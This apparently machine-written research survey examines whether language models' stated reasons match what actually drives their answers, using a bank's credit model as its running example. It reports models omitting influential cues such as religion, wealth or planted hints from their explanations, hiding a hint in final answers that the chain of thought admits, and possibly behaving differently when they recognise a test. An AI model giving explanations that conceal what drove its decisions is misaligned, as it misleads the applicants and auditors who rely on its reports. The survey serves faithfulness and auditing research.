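The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have an unusual habit and asked an investigator to find it. If a model has learned to conceal a word, that word may show up in its activations but nowhere in the conversation, which makes it easy to spot. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is something ordinary in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and nothing marks it as important.

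Karvonen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain the causal link, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. Activations may contain the link in a form that current tools can't extract, or the predictor may need better guidance in using those tools. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

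Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, which could not have seen the published answers in training. In every case, both models named the same cause as the autoencoder within their first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. A defender of the tools might say they are meant to suggest explanations rather than choose between them, but in these cases the models could often suggest the same explanations without the autoencoder.

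### Running the model instead

An objection to all of these tests is that anyone who can carry them out could run the model instead. The tester needs the model's real answers to mark the guesses, so every answer predicted from the explanation is one the tester could get directly.

Karvonen and colleagues accept this and defend the tests as practice for harder questions. A developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so, and perhaps no clean edit to the prompt would settle this. A method that fails on questions with known answers deserves less trust on questions like this one. Success would be weaker evidence, since a method could work on causes in the prompt and still fail on hidden causes, where people need it most.

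The objection mostly holds for a bank's developers. Developers who want to know what the model would do with an income of 50 should run it, particularly since Mayne and colleagues warn that a good average gain does not guarantee anything about a single case. Applicants and outside critics usually cannot run the bank's model, so they have to rely on its explanations. One way to find out whether they should is for someone with access to test the explanations.

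## Whether stated reasons match measured effects

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it gives the wrong cause. Suppose a bank has files on 100 past applicants, half from Northside and half from Southside, and its language model refuses everyone from Northside and approves everyone from Southside. High debts appear in 45 of the Northside files and 5 of the Southside files. The model's stated reason for refusing people is high debt. Someone who predicts its answers from debt alone will be right about 90 of the 100 applicants, compared with about 50 by guessing. But the model would still refuse a Northside applicant if her file showed low debt, and would approve her only if her address were changed to Southside.

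That is a normalized simulatability gain of 0.80, more than twice that of any of the 18 models Mayne and colleagues tested. To catch the error, a tester has to change one concept at a time, measure how much each change affects the answers, and compare those effects with the reasons the model gives.

### Effects on one input and on a population

The effect of a concept on the model's answer to one input x is

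effect = f(x′) − f(x)

where x′ is the same input with the concept changed and f is the model's output. For a population of n inputs, it is the average

effect = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ with the new value) − f(xᵢ with the old value)]

These formulas are simplified from those Toker and colleagues use. For a language model, f is the probability of each possible answer, which the tester may have to estimate from repeated runs.

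In the two-feature loan model, cutting debt by 5 adds 0.3 to every applicant's score, but its effect on decisions varies. Among three applicants who score 0.7, 0.2 and 1.4, the cut changes only the first decision, so the average effect on approvals is 1/3. Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If living in Northside raised the chance of approval by 20 percentage points for half of the applicants and lowered it by the same amount for the rest, the average effect would be zero.

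### Comparing effects with explanations

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mention that concept. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the candidates swapped genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

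The full method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and sorts them into categories.
2. GPT-4o edits the question once for each change, either replacing a concept's value or removing the information.
3. The model under study answers the original and each edited question 50 times, with explanations.
4. A statistical model estimates how far each edit shifts the answers. GPT-4o separately judges how often the explanations imply that the concept had an influence.
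5. The score is the correlation between the effects and the mention rates. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and negative if the explanations tend to mention the less influential concepts.

The size of a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit, and P′(y) is the probability after it. For the nursing candidates, the sum is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. An edit that doesn't change the probabilities gives 0.

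Estimates from a few dozen answers are noisy, so the statistical model pools data across questions. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender matters in most hiring questions, its estimated effect in any one question moves towards the typical size. The final correlations are pooled in the same way.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows the scores with 90% credible intervals.

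| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but some individual mismatches are clear. One medical question describes a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice. The statement that she was "alert and oriented" affected Claude's answers more than any other concept (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

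An even larger mismatch came from a question that asked which of two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the explanations never mentioned wealth and instead cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the wealth information, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, although the evidence about competence was no stronger. The likely cause is safety training, which discourages models from making such judgments about social groups.

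GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question despite a similar omission. Its explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time, although wealth had an effect of 0.28. The score was high because its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.37. A bank that looked only at the score would miss the omission.

Newer models also leave out influential concepts. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight model configurations from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to match clients with financial advisors and name their top three reasons. They then changed each of the client's 18 features in turn, running each change three times. In 57.6% of responses, a feature the model had not named changed the recommendation more often than at least one of the three it had named. This probably overstates the problem, because the comparison is between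 the highest of 15 noisy scores and the lowest of three. In a second task, where each prompt contained only three or four features, the figure was 25.8%.

### Unmentioned influences on loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding influences on a model's decisions that nobody has thought to test. A language model reads 30 inputs and proposes concepts that might matter. For each one, it writes two versions of each test input, one with more of the concept and one with less. The researchers count how often the tested model's decision flips in each direction. They report a concept if the imbalance is statistically significant and the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

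On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion appeared in its stated reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Neither explanation alone would give a reader reason to suspect that religion mattered.

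Arcuschin and colleagues count a concept as cited even if the model says it was "not a factor", which is too generous. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often mentioned loan applicants' demographics and called them irrelevant. If a concept dismissed this way did affect the decision, the explanation would be false, but the method would drop the concept from its results.

### Scoring methods that estimate effects

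Some explanation methods give each concept a number instead of describing reasons in words. Toker and colleagues compare these numbers with effects measured on the pairs of texts they generate from a causal model. Their first measure, error distance, is the gap between a method's estimate and the measured effect, averaged over three ways of calculating distance, so a perfect method scores 0.

The second measure, order-faithfulness, depends only on whether a method puts the effects in the right order. Suppose that improving a job applicant's education raises the probability of a top rating by 0.30, more experience raises it by 0.20 and volunteering raises it by 0.05. A method gives these changes 6, 2 and 3 points. It ranks education above the other two, which is correct, but also ranks volunteering above experience, so it gets two of three pairs right and scores 0.67. The full measure repeats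 this comparison for every possible rating. Order-faithfulness suits methods whose points have no natural unit, because error distance would mean little for them.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity learned from the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model | 0.65 | 0.46 |

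Matching compares the model's output on a text with its output on the most similar existing text that has the new concept value. The best version measures similarity with a small model trained on the same task. Random ordering would score about 0.5 if there were no ties, so even this version is only about halfway between chance and a perfect score. It did worse on GPT-4o (0.70) than on DeBERTa (0.88), a small trained classifier.

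Rewriting by a language model had beaten matching on the human-edited restaurant reviews. It may have done poorly here partly because the measured effects include knock-on changes in other concepts, which a rewriter can't reproduce without knowing the causal model's equations.

Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive five models were to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all answers. When they changed a job applicant's gender, the total was 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for the three models trained on the dataset. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may explain the two lower figures. These figures could also be lower because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were not trained on this dataset, in which gender affects the outcome through concepts such as education.

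The pattern also has exceptions. When GPT-4o predicted whether a nurse would experience violence at work, changing the nurse's race moved its output by 0.72, more than for any other model. But changing race in these texts can also change other concepts, so the result does not show that GPT-4o responded to race itself.

### Planting a cue

In a hint test, the tester adds a cue likely to influence the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues popularised this test in 2023 by showing that models were swayed by suggested answers and other biases in the prompt without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

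Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. For example, one hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint:

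admission rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning admits / all switches to the hinted answer

Models admitted 69.7% of switches overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They admitted 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

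These rates depend heavily on what counts as an admission. Young's second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models. For hints from the professor, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, while Claude gave 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as worked out independently would pass the keyword test, but Claude might not count it as an admission.

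Users who see only the final answer may see even fewer acknowledgments of the hint. In a rougher keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a bank shows applicants only the final answers, it should test those answers separately.

A model may switch its answer by chance rather than because of the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hint.

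How often a model admits to using a cue also depends on the cue's form and position. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's views, such as that the user was politically liberal. They counted an admission only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. Every model admitted this more often when the cue stated the preference outright than when the model had to infer it, for example from emails. The rate was also higher when the cue was in the user's message than when a software tool returned it.

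Chance may explain part of these gaps. Each topic had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers matched the side the clue favoured. Some of those answers might have been the same without the clue, in which case the model had no influence to report.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They gave models a question without the hint, along with the reasoning each model had written when it saw the hint. This reasoning made the hinted answer more likely even when it didn't mention the hint. The written reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not just a justification added afterwards.

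Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and found that, for Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations admitted the hint was close to 90%. But 16 attempts would give the same result if each explanation had only a 13% chance of admitting it, and an applicant normally gets one explanation. Their automatic judge also detected only 31% of the admissions that people had marked, although their comparisons with other faithfulness tests held up when they excluded every explanation that contained words from the hint.

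The objection is a good reason not to say that every omission makes an explanation a false account of the reasoning. It matters less to an auditor, who needs to know whether an explanation would reveal the influence of a town or a religion.

Admission rates are flawed in a different way, because a model could score 100% by mentioning everything in the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a measure from Siegel and colleagues that also includes concepts that don't influence the answer. Suppose that 40 of 100 inserted phrases change the answer, and the explanations mention 30 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60. The admission rate is 75%, but the correlation between influence and mention is only 0.49. If the explanations mentioned all 100 phrases, the correlation would be undefined because mentions would not vary.

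### Edits that change two concepts

All of these tests depend on how accurate the edits are. When Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, it swapped their genders too. When it removed one patient's vital signs, it also removed his body mass index. In another case, it listed a patient's "reason for the medical visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, although the same words expressed both, so no edit could remove one and keep the other.

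Arcuschin and colleagues dropped 42% of their candidate concepts because a judge model found that the edits also changed something else. Dropping them is safer than keeping them, but a concept that is hard to edit without changing something else can still influence decisions.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) try to cancel the unwanted changes by rewriting each text twice. They studied reward models, which score responses when developers train language models. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite had typos, so comparing the two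 gives the correct effect of zero.

This works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the concept under study. Fixing typos meets the first condition, but swapping gender along with race does not, because a second swap would probably reverse both, and the two rewrites would still differ in gender.

### Concepts that matter only in combination

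Changing one concept at a time can give the wrong answer even if every edit is perfect. Suppose a model refuses an applicant with a low income and high debt, either of which would be enough for a refusal. Raising only her income doesn't change the decision, and neither does cutting only her debt. Both measured effects are zero, so a true explanation that named both problems would look false.

Pawar and colleagues therefore add a test of sufficiency. They keep one feature, hide the others and check whether the decision stays the same. In this example, a low income alone still leads to refusal, so it counts as a reason. If the model refused only people with both problems, neither problem would be sufficient, but changing either one would reverse the decision. A tester needs both tests to distinguish these cases.

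Hiding features can give misleading results, because a client profile with 17 of 18 fields marked "unknown" is unlike any real one. A model might recommend the same default advisor whichever field remains. If it also recommended that advisor for the full profile, every feature would look sufficient.

The number of combinations to test directly grows quickly. With 18 features there are 153 pairs, and with 1,000 there are almost half a million. *SPEX* (2025) makes the search manageable by assuming that a few combinations drive most outputs, and reports that it can find them in inputs with about 1,000 parts. The paper cites earlier evidence for that assumption, but a tester would still need to check it for a particular credit model.

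### Effects that depend on wording

The same concept can have different effects depending on how the edit expresses it, so a single figure can hide these differences. In their hiring test, Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender in several ways, including pronouns, first names and phrases such as "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points in the versions where they reported an unmentioned bias. They excluded the results from other versions because the model's reasoning cited gender too often for it to count as unmentioned.

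*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' self-explanations because the models are so sensitive to small changes in the prompt. This is a strong objection to tests that rely on one edit and one run, but a control with harmless paraphrases can measure that sensitivity.

Pawar and colleagues ran such a control on models that rated the risk of users' prompts from 1 to 5. Replacing a risky passage with another of the same kind changed the rating in about 31% of runs. Replacing the concept that the model ranked first with a contrasting one changed it in about 71%, so the concept itself seems to matter, but the 71% figure alone would exaggerate its effect. If rewording applications changed a bank model's decisions about 31% of the time, an explanation that mentioned only debt would omit the effect of wording.

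## Asking a model what it would have decided

A bank that uses a language model could try asking the model for counterfactual explanations instead of searching for them. Suppose the model has refused the invented applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. A developer could ask the model to change the application into one it would approve, and it might return the same application with an income of 60. This edit is a self-generated counterfactual. The developer could also propose an edit, such as cutting the debt to 10, and ask whether the model would then approve the application. This is a request for self-prediction.

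A model asked for an edit that would change its decision can choose an extreme one. Raising the applicant's income to a million would probably get her approved, but it would reveal almost nothing about where the decision boundary lies. Tests of self-generated counterfactuals therefore need to measure the size of the edit as well as whether it changes the decision. A yes/no question about a given edit prevents the model from choosing an extreme one, but guessing would get about half of the answers right in a balanced test.

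### Checking the reply in a fresh conversation

Either reply is only a claim about the model, so the developer has to check it by running the model on the edited application. The developer should do this in a new conversation, because the old one also contains the refusal, the request for an approval and the proposed edit. Real applications don't include these, and any of them could affect the answer.

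Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer a question, edit it to get a different answer, and then answer the edited version with and without the earlier exchange in context. On school maths problems, Mistral Small 24B gave its target answer 86% of the time with the exchange in context and 0% of the time without it.

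In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a care package weighed 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh conversation.

Keeping the earlier exchange in context can also make edits look worse than they are. In invented decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, it lowered the success rate for five of the seven models. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 77% with the exchange and 90% without it. A tester who used the old conversation would not know whether the result was too high or too low.

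Success in fresh conversations depended heavily on the task. Six of the seven models succeeded on 84% to 99% of film reviews, where changing a few words of praise or criticism is often enough. No model exceeded 13% on the maths problems. The maths results may reflect arithmetic ability as much as self-knowledge, because the models had to answer without written working.

### Valid edits are far from minimal

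Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured the size of the edits, but they could not tell how small a successful edit could have been. That requires the model's answer to every possible input, which nobody can collect for free text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got round this with three small grids that contain every combination of a few features:

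- **Income:** 80 ages and 24 levels of education, making 1,920 people. The model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000.
- **House prices:** 20 floor areas and various numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, making 1,600 houses. The model predicts whether each costs more than $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease:** 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, making 1,936 patients. The model predicts whether each has the disease.

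They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The test has four steps:

1. The model makes a prediction for every case in the grid, which maps its decision boundary completely.
2. For each case, the researchers continue the conversation and ask the model to revise the case so that it would give the other answer.
3. They look up the revised case in the map. Because the map comes from separate conversations, this is equivalent to a fresh run.
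4. If the answer flips, they compare the revision with the closest case in the grid that would also have flipped it.

For the comparison, they divide the change in each feature by that feature's range and average the results, which gives a distance between 0 and 1. The excess distance is how much further the model went than it needed to:

excess distance = distance to the model's revision − distance to the closest case that flips the answer

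Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old, and the closest case that flips the prediction is the same person at 34. Ages in the grid span 79 years and education does not change, so the distance is (4/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.03. If the model gives an age of 50 instead, the distance is about 0.13 and the excess is about 0.10.

Mayne and colleagues made the request in two ways. In the free version, they asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In the minimal version, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid revisions.

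| Grid | Valid, free request | Valid, minimal request | Excess distance, free | Excess distance, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The free revisions nearly always worked because they were so large. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the grid, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That counterfactual is true but uninformative, because it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

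When asked for minimal revisions, the models seem mostly to have changed too little. If they had a rough idea of the boundary and missed it equally often on either side, about half of their revisions would be valid. On the income grid, Claude Sonnet 3.7 exceeded that level, at 67%, and GPT-4.1, Gemma and o3 were close to it, but no model reached it on the other two grids. The models found the closest valid case 15% of the time on average, compared with 3% for free requests.

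The small excess distances for minimal requests are less impressive than they look because they exclude failed revisions, and the successful ones probably started close to the boundary, where a small change was enough. The validity figures may be too harsh, since a revision that misses by one year of age counts the same as one that misses by thirty. A bank could still use a near miss as the starting point for a search.

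### Why the models miss the boundary

The pattern held for Llama 3.3 70B with three other distance measures and with twenty rewordings of each request. It also held when the models ran at a temperature of 1. Mayne and colleagues then looked at three possible causes.

One possibility was that the boundary moved between runs, leaving the model with no fixed target. Across 50 wordings of the income question, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions changed only in a narrow band near the boundary. Of its failed revisions, 91.4% would have failed under all 50 wordings.

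The models might also have been unable to work out distances. The researchers gave them a house and asked which of four others was closest. Claude, GPT-4.1, Gemma and Llama chose correctly 58% to 72% of the time, so trouble with distances may explain some of their failures. But o3 was always right, yet produced valid minimal revisions in only 32% to 50% of cases, depending on the grid.

The remaining possibility was that the models did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning about house prices. The model relied on general ideas, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and treated the answer it was predicting as someone else's.

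They then instructed the model to propose at least five revisions, predict its own answer to each and use that prediction to adjust the next one. It followed the instructions, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of its predictions seemed to be wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is unsurprising because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in another conversation.

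### Larger and newer models

Larger models are better, at least up to a point, at editing an input so that their own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, by having them edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

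Larger models did better in most of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, although they write that smaller models tended to do better. The larger Llama model beat the smaller one on all six datasets, and the larger Gemma model won on four. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between general ability and performance, but all of their open models had at least 27 billion parameters. Size may matter less above that level, and it may help more with validity than with finding the smallest change.

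Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to identify the words behind its decision before editing them. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they flipped the answer less often. A bank that chose the prompt with the more sensible-looking edits could end up with the less accurate one.

The study appeared in September 2026, but the models in it date from 2024. Karvonen and colleagues tested a model from 2026, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that it predicted itself poorly despite its size. They showed it answers that agreed with a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, and asked whether removing the cue would change the answer. It almost always said no. In a test where the correct answer was "yes" half the time, it scored 50% when the cue was the user's opinion and about 59% when the cue was a hint in an exam question.

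### Training models to predict themselves

If ordinary training does not reward self-prediction, developers can add training that does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the short answers they would give to other prompts. For example, a model might see an unfinished list of animals and have to predict the second letter of the animal it would name next. Asking about a feature of the answer prevents the model from simply answering the original prompt.

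Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The training did not help with features of longer texts, such as the main character's name in a story the model would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its short answer internally and then identify the feature, which would be much harder with a whole story.

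Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the approach to the causes of an answer. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the original, unchanged model's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The copy was fully correct 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training.

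Training a model on explanations can also change its decisions, so a bank that deployed the trained copy might get accurate explanations of a model it no longer used. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B to explain its original answers, with a penalty for changing its behaviour. Some answers changed anyway, and the researchers looked at cases where the accurate explanation differed between the original and trained models.

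On exam questions with hints, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of those cases, although all of its training examples described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgments that could depend on whether the user told the story in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better.

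The training examples did not have to describe the model being trained. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's answers, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The two models' explanations agreed on only 53% of the examples. In another experiment, however, accuracy collapsed when 40% or more of the explanations were wrong at random, so it is unclear how much the two models' explanations can differ before the method fails.

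The most promising result for a bank that refits its model came when the researchers taught Qwen answers to nonsense exam questions without any explanations. For 90.5% of those answers, the model correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint. The effects of training on explanations might therefore survive some later changes to a model, although each experiment involved only one type of cue, chosen in advance.

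### From planted hints to ordinary behaviour

A method that helps models explain the effect of planted hints may not help as much with other influences on their answers. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models to acknowledge a hint in their chain of thought only when it had affected their answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

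Karvonen and colleagues therefore used their CHIVE pipeline to create more varied training data. Each example asked the model whether a proposed edit to one of its own conversations would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. Claude Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself. Self-investigation is the more realistic test for a leading model, since there would be no much stronger model to study it. They trained each Qwen model on roughly 40,000 of these yes/no questions. The investigations of Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000.

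Both models then did better on two types of cue that the training had not targeted. The table shows accuracy calculated from the published error rates; guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the same conversations but was not trained on either model.

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
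| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Even after training, the larger model still identified only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer, up from none before. An auditor who relied on the model's reports would conclude that users' opinions hardly ever affected its answers.

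Both models also improved on new CHIVE cases, including conversations from a different source, and ended up close to Opus on all of these sets. That is a large improvement, but it means a strong outside model could predict their behaviour about as well just by reading the conversation.

Training on written explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues taught the models to list the causes of a behaviour, along with edits that would demonstrate each one. A developer could use such a list to discover a cause nobody had thought to ask about. On the cue tests, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at identifying whether the cue was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus at 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, it named the user's opinion as the cause in more than 80% of cases, whether or not the opinion had affected its behaviour.

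On the new CHIVE cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. A strong predictor could already infer much from the conversation, so relying on the explanations was more likely to make its predictions worse.

### The dispute over privileged access

A trained model might predict itself well because it has learned its habits from the training examples, as another model could. It might also have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer cannot use. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better than the second model does, that is evidence of privileged access.

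| Study | What the models predicted | Model studied | Its own accuracy | Another model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of a short answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of a short answer | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether the user could sway its answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing an exam hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
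| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of varied edits | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | No better than the other model's | – |

Guo and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues as evidence for privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues write that Binder and colleagues found none in tests with hints. Both descriptions are accurate. The main experiments found a clear advantage for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but a smaller experiment found none when it tested whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would influence an answer.

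The disagreement between Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues is harder to explain, because both used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their more varied task needs more training data before any advantage appears. They trained each model on 23,944 examples.

The length of the answers may also matter. In the exam test, Qwen3-8B has to predict the single letter it would choose without the hint, which it may be able to compute internally, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. Most CHIVE cases concern how often something occurs across many long responses, which a model probably cannot compute before giving a one-word reply. This explanation would fit the failure of self-prediction on stories and reviews, but nobody has tested it directly on this pair of models.

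*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the more basic objection that two models with different training data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither has special access to its own workings. Binder and colleagues partly answer this by testing pairs of models in both directions. Llama and GPT-4o each predicted itself better than the other could, so greater capability alone cannot explain the advantage. But each model might still learn patterns like its own more easily.

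A result from Li and colleagues supports this possibility. They trained several models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. In this task, a separate but similar model did as well as the model being studied.

Guo and colleagues found that when their model's behaviour changed during training, its explanations changed to match, even though the training examples stayed the same. They also altered the model's internal activity and found that changes that shifted its answers tended to shift its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The explanations therefore seem to depend partly on the same internal processes as the answers. This is stronger evidence than an accuracy score, but it comes from a model trained on one narrow task.

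*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the 2026 study of 18 models, also found a small advantage for self-explanations over outsiders' explanations of the same answer. Two differences between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict the CHIVE result. The outsiders in the 2026 study had no special training on the model they were helping to predict, whereas the outsider in the CHIVE test had seen almost 24,000 examples of its behaviour. The 2026 study also scored written explanations by how much they helped a separate predictor, while the CHIVE test scored yes/no predictions directly.

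Both results could therefore be right. A model may start out slightly better at explaining itself, but an outside model may catch up by studying enough of its answers. Researchers could test this by training the outside models in the 2026 study on past answers from the model they are explaining before they write their explanations. If the advantage disappeared, a bank would lose little by having a separate model explain its credit decisions.

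## Replaying past inputs through a new model

A bank that wants to know how a new credit model would treat its applicants can run the model on applications it already has on file. This is replay: running a new model on recorded inputs from an earlier deployment. For the loan model in the running example, it goes like this:

1. Draw a random sample of past applications. Each should contain what the old model received at the time and nothing that arrived later.
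2. Run the old model on the sample again and check its answers against the recorded decisions. A mismatch means that the replay differs from the original conditions or that a loan officer overruled the model.
3. Run the new model on the same sample.
4. Compare the two models' answers.

Suppose the bank has refitted its model and kept the threshold of 1.0, and the new formula is

score = 0.04 × income − 0.03 × debt

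The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 now scores 1.6 − 0.45 = 1.15, so the new model approves an application that the old one refused with a score of 0.7.

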